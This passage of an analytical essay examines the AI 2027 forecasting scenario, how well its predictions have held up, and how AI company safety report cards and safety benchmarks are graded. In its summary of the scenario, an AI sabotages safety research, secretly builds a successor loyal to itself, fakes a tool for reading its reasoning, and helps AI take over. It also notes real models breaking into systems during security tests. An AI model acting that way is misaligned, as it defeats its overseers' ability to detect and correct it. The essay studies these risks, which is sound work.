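In the story, OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. By March, Agent-3 has automated coding and OpenBrain is improving its algorithms four times as fast as it could without AI. By September, Agent-4 is better than people at AI research, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo about this. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

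The story splits at this vote. In the *race* ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of people. AI systems gradually take over the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the *slowdown* ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read, and uses that system to develop a safe successor.

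Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, but they don't recommend it. In that ending, ten to twenty executives and officials control the world's most powerful AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Someone who wants to avoid extinction would much prefer the second, but it may be very different from MacAskill's viatopia.

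### Counting the matches

An independent tracker, whose author has no connection with the scenario's authors, follows 53 of its predictions. After about a year, the counts were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. The share rises to 61% if we exclude the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if we also exclude the "emerging" ones.

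The tracker's author concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Most capabilities were arriving later than predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI system would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Predictions about security and government did better. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. The tracker's author compared this with the scenario's Agent-2 in early 2027, which would make it about a year early. The later incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during security tests are also consistent with the author's conclusion.

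But the timing depends on which passage we compare the event with. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares Mythos's hacking ability with a passage about Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison, the real event came a few months later than in the scenario.

Some matches are also loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers". FutureSearch compares this to the Defense Department labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the department's terms. Both involve a government and AI safety, but the label targeted a whole company rather than individual employees, and a judge blocked it. A generous reader could probably find a real event to match almost any sentence in the story. FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many details were right or how close they were.

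### From 65% of the pace to five months ahead

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, tries to measure the scenario's accuracy more exactly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a four-step method: write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match.

In February 2026 the group estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on time. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would fall 32 to 51 months after publication (21 / 0.65 and 33 / 0.65), between late 2027 and mid-2029.

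The 65% depends on averaging over categories, which the group did because seven of its 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%.

Early checks by other people were also fairly favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had thought the scenario far-fetched, moved their median date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

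In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of that rise may be because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low. They also reported a clear miss, since China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026 in the scenario and they saw no sign of this.

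The largest change came in November, when METR, the testing organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

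All of them now think that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI working alone will probably do better research than the best human researchers could do without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this even odds of happening by the end of 2028.

So the claim that capabilities are behind the scenario's schedule is out of date, at least for the capability that matters most to the scenario. But the new figure is less solid than it looks, because it covers one measure at one company, and that measure was behind schedule in February. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

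### Why a match can't tell us the ending

Everything in the story before the October 2027 vote happens in both endings. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let R mean that the world is heading for the race ending, S that it is heading for the slowdown ending, and E that some predicted event happens:

P(R|E) / P(S|E) = [P(R) / P(S)] × [P(E|R) / P(E|S)]

The left side is the odds between the endings after the event, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how likely the event was on the way to each ending. If the event was 90% likely on both paths, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after 27 such matches.

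Matches are evidence about whether the world resembles the scenario at all. Suppose we start by giving AI 2027's "race" ending a 10% chance, its "slowdown" ending a 10% chance, and something else an 80% chance. Then an event happens that was 60% likely on the way to either ending, but 30% likely otherwise. Each ending's chance rises to 17%, and the chance of something else falls to 67%. Four more independent events of the same kind would raise each ending's chance to 44%, so the two endings would still be equally likely.

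This can still change a position forecast. If the race ending always leads to extinction, the slowdown ending never does, and everything else carries a 5% risk, the first event raises the total risk of extinction from 14% to 20%. The forecaster is more worried because a fast and dangerous transition looks more likely, though she has learned nothing about how people will handle it.

In July 2026 Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, made a position forecast when he told Axios that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo". He may well be right, but the scenario's accurate early predictions are not enough to show it, because they would have been just as accurate if we were heading for the slowdown ending.

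Faster technical progress could make one ending more likely if politics doesn't speed up as well. The scenario's oversight committee doesn't exist until October 2027. If the technical events came five months early and the political ones came on time, OpenBrain would have to decide what to do about Agent-4 before the committee existed. We can't use the scenario to estimate how much this matters, because both endings follow the same timetable up to the committee's vote.

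### Events that separate the endings

Only a few of the scenario's events differ between the two endings:

| Event | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes |
| A memo about a misaligned AI leaks | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown in 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Most people come to believe that alignment is solved | Yes | Yes |
| The leading company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust | Yes | No |
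| It brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers | No | Yes |
| It replaces its best AI with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read | No | Yes |

Negotiations with China fail in both endings of AI 2027, so we couldn't use a failed negotiation to tell whether we were heading for disaster. Apparent success at alignment is no more informative, because in the race ending OpenBrain's AI builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

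The last event in the table would be much better evidence. Suppose a company is 60% likely to make that replacement if the world is heading for something like the slowdown ending, but 10% likely if it is heading for the race ending. If we start from even odds, seeing the replacement happen would raise the chance of the slowdown ending to about 86%.

Milder versions of these events have already happened. Some seem closer to AI 2027's slowdown ending, and others to its race ending. METR's staff got deep access to Anthropic, while in the scenario OpenBrain lets outsiders in only after the vote to slow down. But METR was there to measure acceleration, and Anthropic could redact METR's report. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, which looks more like the race ending.

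The next test may come soon. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Because this threshold is crossed on the way to both of the scenario's endings, whether the company then slows down would be far more informative about which ending is more likely.

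Some of the scenario's mistakes may be more informative than its successes. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project estimated in February that the top American companies were within two months of each other. A smaller lead gives a company less time to spend on safety, which makes the race ending more likely. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, explores a version of the story with two rivals only a month behind. China has not merged its AI companies as it does in the scenario, and this probably makes the race ending less likely, because fear of China was the main argument against slowing down.

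Unfortunately, the scenario is least reliable for the period when it would be most useful. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises in the scenario's April 2027 because that is the last period that feels anywhere close to "a robust prediction". The vote comes six months later. The clearest signs of which way the vote went come later still, and in the race ending people then have only a few months to change course.

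### Planning for several futures at once

If nobody can reliably predict which ending is coming, a government could look for policies that would help in both. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues for this kind of *scenario planning*, which means judging a strategy against several plausible futures instead of just one. As evidence that AI progress is hard to predict, it cites disagreements among AI experts and a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which forecasters narrowly beat chance.

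Planners build their scenarios from *strategic parameters*, the uncertain features of the world that affect which policy is best. One example combines three dates for artificial general intelligence (in about five years, in about 20 years, or much later) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the parameters together can change the conclusion, because more time may be better if safety is hard, but a planner might prefer AI to arrive sooner if safety is easy.

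The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486, so they mostly looked at one parameter at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, so they surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that summarised clusters of their answers. This is manageable, but the scenarios then depend on the quality of the expert forecasts they were supposed to complement.

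Convergence Analysis accepts that scenario planning can't replace forecasting. Most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Scenarios can help them choose what to forecast. For example, planners could use the table above to ask forecasters whether a leading company will withdraw a model from internal use over safety concerns by 2028. That question would be more useful for position forecasting than another one about benchmark scores.

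A story as detailed as *AI 2027* also carries a risk that a grid of nine scenarios doesn't. Details make a story easier to imagine and so more convincing, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance. Adding an eleventh step with the same 80% chance lowers this to 9%, even if that step explains the other ten so well that readers find the story more believable. Judging the longer story to be more likely is an example of what psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

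Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario "one of many possible futures". They chose to be specific because vague claims are hard to check, and because working through a whole story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. These are good reasons to write a detailed scenario, but they don't make its details likely. Readers may give the scenario credit for loose matches, such as a government quarrelling with an AI company, and then put more trust in specific predictions like a 6–4 vote or biological weapons in 2030. The broader claim that a company might keep using an AI it has reason to distrust is much more likely to be true than any particular version of it.

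### Hundreds of scenarios on demand

*AI 2027* took months to write and has two endings. Forethought's February 2026 proposal describes AI tools that could produce hundreds of scenarios on demand. A user would describe a situation and a policy. The system would identify the main people and organisations involved, then simulate events over time. AI models would generate each participant's actions, and another model, the "game master", would determine the results. After many runs, the system would report how often each outcome occurred and which moments led to different outcomes.

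A tool like this could search for events that distinguish good endings from bad ones. Suppose that 100 of 400 simulated futures end well. If a leading company withdraws a suspect model in 60 of those 100, but in only 60 of the 300 that end badly, the withdrawal is three times as likely in a future that ends well. Half of the 120 futures with a withdrawal end well, compared with a quarter of all 400.

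These findings would describe the simulator, though, and might not hold in the real world. If the game master is too optimistic about how governments react to warnings, all 400 runs will share that bias, and running 4,000 more won't remove it.

Forethought proposes an automated forecasting tool that would be as easy to use as a search engine. It would make a question precise, look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent information and give a probability. In February 2026, Forethought judged that AI systems were already comparable to strong human forecasters. The best models have improved a great deal since then, so they probably forecast better now, but higher scores in mathematics or on puzzles don't show by how much. Position forecasts are unlike anything in the models' training, and Forethought warned that models often failed to recognise such questions. It also warned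 that their calibration was inconsistent.

Developers have a clear way to improve a model's forecasts on short-term questions, because they can train it on its scores once the questions resolve. They get much less feedback on scenarios about 2030 before that year arrives. To test a simulator on past events instead, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before those events, because an ordinary model's training data already includes what happened.

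*AI 2027* is a good test of Forethought's idea of judging a scenario by the parts that resolve early. Its early predictions give us some reason to trust its authors about how fast AI is advancing, but not about what people will do when an AI seems dangerous. Similarly, a simulator that correctly predicted every benchmark score up to 2029 could still be wrong about the vote.

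## Grading present safety: company report cards and safety benchmarks

The ending of *AI 2027* depends on how one company behaves when it has reason to distrust its own AI. We can't observe that decision in advance, but experts can grade AI companies' current safety practices, and researchers can test how safely the companies' models behave. Both methods measure present safety, so readers have to infer what the results mean for the future.

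### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times since December 2024. Its latest report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Do outside experts test models before release? | C+ (three companies) |
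| Current harms | 9 | How do models score on safety benchmarks? | B− (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Does the company set measurable risk thresholds? | B− (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Does it have a credible plan for catastrophic risks? | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Does its whistleblower policy follow good practice? | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Does it publish the standing instructions it gives its models? | B+ (Anthropic) |

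The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven academics and policy experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each of the domains they know best. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F 0. A domain's score is the average of its graders' grades, and a company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

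The graders decide how much each indicator matters, so this index has the same weighting problems as the AGI readiness index, but here readers can't see the weights. The six domains count equally, so a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+.

### Four report cards in 19 months

The institute first published the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which graded six companies. It published a second edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in July 2025 and a third, also called *AI Safety Index* (2025), that December. The table gives each company's overall score.

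| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
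| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The best-known companies improved a lot in the first year. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, scores fell for seven of the eight companies graded in both, and only Meta's rose.

Some of these changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. If four people grade each domain, changing three of their 24 grades for OpenAI from a B to a B− would lower its score by more than that.

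Larger changes can mislead too. Z.ai's score almost halved in seven months and then almost doubled in five, but it seems unlikely that the company's safety changed that much. The graders and questions changed between editions. Only four people have graded all four editions. The first edition had 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets, while the second had 34, according to the two-page summary in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025).

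### What moved the grades in 2026

A company's grade could improve because its systems have become safer, because it has disclosed more, or because the graders have changed their criteria. All three seem to have affected the 2026 results.

Disclosure probably helps explain why Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta answered this survey but not the December one, while xAI did the reverse. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta rose from a D− to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D. The answers also give graders evidence for other domains, such as details of unpublished whistleblower policies.

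The survey can't be the whole explanation. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and the graders found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. For example, it doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

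The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D−, and one grader cited a $375 million jury finding over child safety, the kind of evidence the new incident indicator covers. Meta's newest model also had no results on any of the four benchmark indicators. Meta's grade could therefore have fallen even if its products were no more harmful than before.

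The clearest change in the companies' behaviour was for the worse, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

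One grader wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B−, because its detailed definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review impressed the graders. A framework can become more detailed while committing the company to less. Whether a company would stop probably matters more to a position forecaster than how detailed its framework is, and here the grade rose while the commitment to stop weakened.

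A stable grade is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 for a year while its models have become far more capable. If the graders applied a fixed standard, its safety practices didn't improve as the danger grew. If they raised the standard as the models became more powerful, its practices improved about as fast as the standard rose. The institute asks graders to use an absolute standard, but its description of an A in risk assessment includes "state-of-the-art evaluations", and the state of the art changes. The index therefore can't show whether the safety range is keeping up with the frontier.

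The graders used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google and Meta, which came first, third and fourth in the index, later disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. These disclosures don't show that the grades were wrong, because companies with very capable models have more opportunities for such incidents, and transparent companies are more likely to report them. To test the grades fairly against later incidents, an outside body would need to look equally hard for them at every company.

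### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks leave less to a grader's judgement, but a model may do well on a safety test just because it is good at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and took three steps:

1. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
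2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

The measure in the third step is Spearman's correlation. If there are n models with no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

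ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and opposite rankings give −1. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability. On a test of sycophancy, more capable models more often gave the answer the user seemed to want, and the correlation between capability and safety was −66.8%. The correlation was −87.5% on a test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, where knowing more counts as less safe.

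These correlations are approximate because they come from only 26 models. Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 40%, but with so few models, a measured correlation of 40% could easily reflect a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70%. This uncertainty matters much less for TruthfulQA because its measured correlation is high.

*Safetywashing* means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Some results from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, can be used this way. Some BBQ questions leave the answer unclear, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Others state the answer in the text and serve only as a comparison, so they mostly test reading. Scores on the second kind had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

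Suppose a 10-point gain in capability usually brings an 8-point gain on a truthfulness test. If a company releases a model that is 10 points more capable and scores 8 points higher on truthfulness, it can honestly announce a record, but it has made no more progress on truthfulness than we would expect from capability alone. If the model had scored 12 points higher, the extra 4 points would be evidence of some separate progress.

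A benchmark whose scores simply rise with capability therefore can't show that safety is catching up with capability. Even the extra 4 points wouldn't show whether the model was safer overall, since a more capable model can do more damage when something goes wrong.

A high correlation with capability isn't necessarily bad news. If more capable models are more truthful, untruthfulness is shrinking without any special effort, and a position forecaster should take this into account. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is a good measure of safety. A test of whether a model prefers even numbers to odd ones might also have a low correlation, though that preference is irrelevant to safety.

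### Safety benchmarks in 2026

The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now very old, but the study still affects how people measure safety. The 2026 index includes six tests from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where Ren worked, partly because they have a low correlation with capability, and it cites the 2024 study in support.

That may no longer be true of all six. One of them measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy on very hard academic questions. In 2024, performance on a similar measure had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. In the index's May 2026 results, the four American models scored best, followed by the three Chinese models and then France's Mistral. This order looks a lot like a ranking by general capability. Eight models are too few to settle the question, but Ren and colleagues had already found that some older robustness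 tests, which may once have measured something separate, had come to correlate with capability. They recommended checking the correlations regularly as training methods change.

Safety benchmarks can also disagree, so a single result can mislead. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break common laws and company policies. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score in the index, at 0.94 out of 1. But on a test of refusing hazardous virology questions, where 0 is best and 100 is worst, it scored 98.4, compared with 42.3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

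The evidence given to the graders also contained at least one error. The index lists an average AIR-Bench score of 0.77 for Google's model, which is lower than all four category scores listed below it. The error probably had little effect on a grade that covers nine indicators, but it is a reason to check the index's evidence as well as its conclusions.

### Progress that needs judgement

Researchers can make fast progress on a safety problem once they have a good way to score it. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

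This is real progress, and it supports Carlsmith's hope that AI workers could help extend the safety range. But the agents were working to improve a numerical score, and much of safety research involves judgments that have no such score, such as which problems matter and which proposals are worth trying.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, also from August 2026. They gave AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs, scores from about 40% to 60% would be fairly common. Even the best model may therefore have had little of the skill the test measures.

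Newer models have not done better. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other models had scored close to chance. The results suggest that the ability to judge safety research hasn't improved along with general capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But the test used too few pairs to show that models are getting worse at judging safety research.

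If people match the experts' choices only about three times in four, informed people will probably disagree about whether a new technique is an important advance. The experts' choices may also be wrong, because nobody yet knows which proposals would make a superintelligent system safer.

As AI does more of the research, the failures that people can measure may decline quickly, and benchmark scores will improve as they do. If the failures that matter most are harder to measure, those scores will make the world look safer than it is.

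### Points for filling in a questionnaire

A score can become less informative once people have a reason to raise it. This is *Goodhart's law*, which Ren and colleagues quote in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For the first AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies an 85-question survey and lowered the transparency grade of any company that didn't engage with it by one step. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers. Both received a C for transparency, the highest grade in that domain, while Anthropic, which had referred the institute to its published material, received a D+. xAI received an F in each of risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety.

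Before the index existed, a company willing to answer 85 questions about safety probably took the subject seriously. Once answering improves its grade, a careless company also has a reason to answer, so a completed survey is weaker evidence of care. The effect on the overall score was small, since a step of 0.3 points in one of six domains changes it by only 0.05. More important indicators can weaken in the same way, since a company could write a longer safety framework mainly to get a better grade.

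The Future of Life Institute can reply that it wants companies to disclose more, whatever their motives. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Two companies gave substantial answers to the survey in 2024, and five submitted responses in each of the last two editions. Cumming's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), called the December 2025 responses "a win for transparency". The institute also reports that Anthropic had promised by then to publish its whistleblower policy and had done so by the next edition. An employee worried about a dangerous model can use that policy even if Anthropic published it only to improve its grade.

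I find this reply fairly convincing as a defence of publishing grades, though it is hard to know how much credit the index deserves. Companies were also preparing for new laws in Europe and several US states, which may be the main reason they published fuller frameworks. The pressure doesn't work on every company either. xAI stopped answering the survey, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a similar project that raised its standards that year, reports that some key companies didn't prepare the disclosures it asked for.

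The reply is weaker as a defence of using the grades to forecast, because a company can disclose more without becoming any safer. Forecasters would learn more if someone independent checked the disclosures. In 2026 the graders found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which could give future graders evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts.
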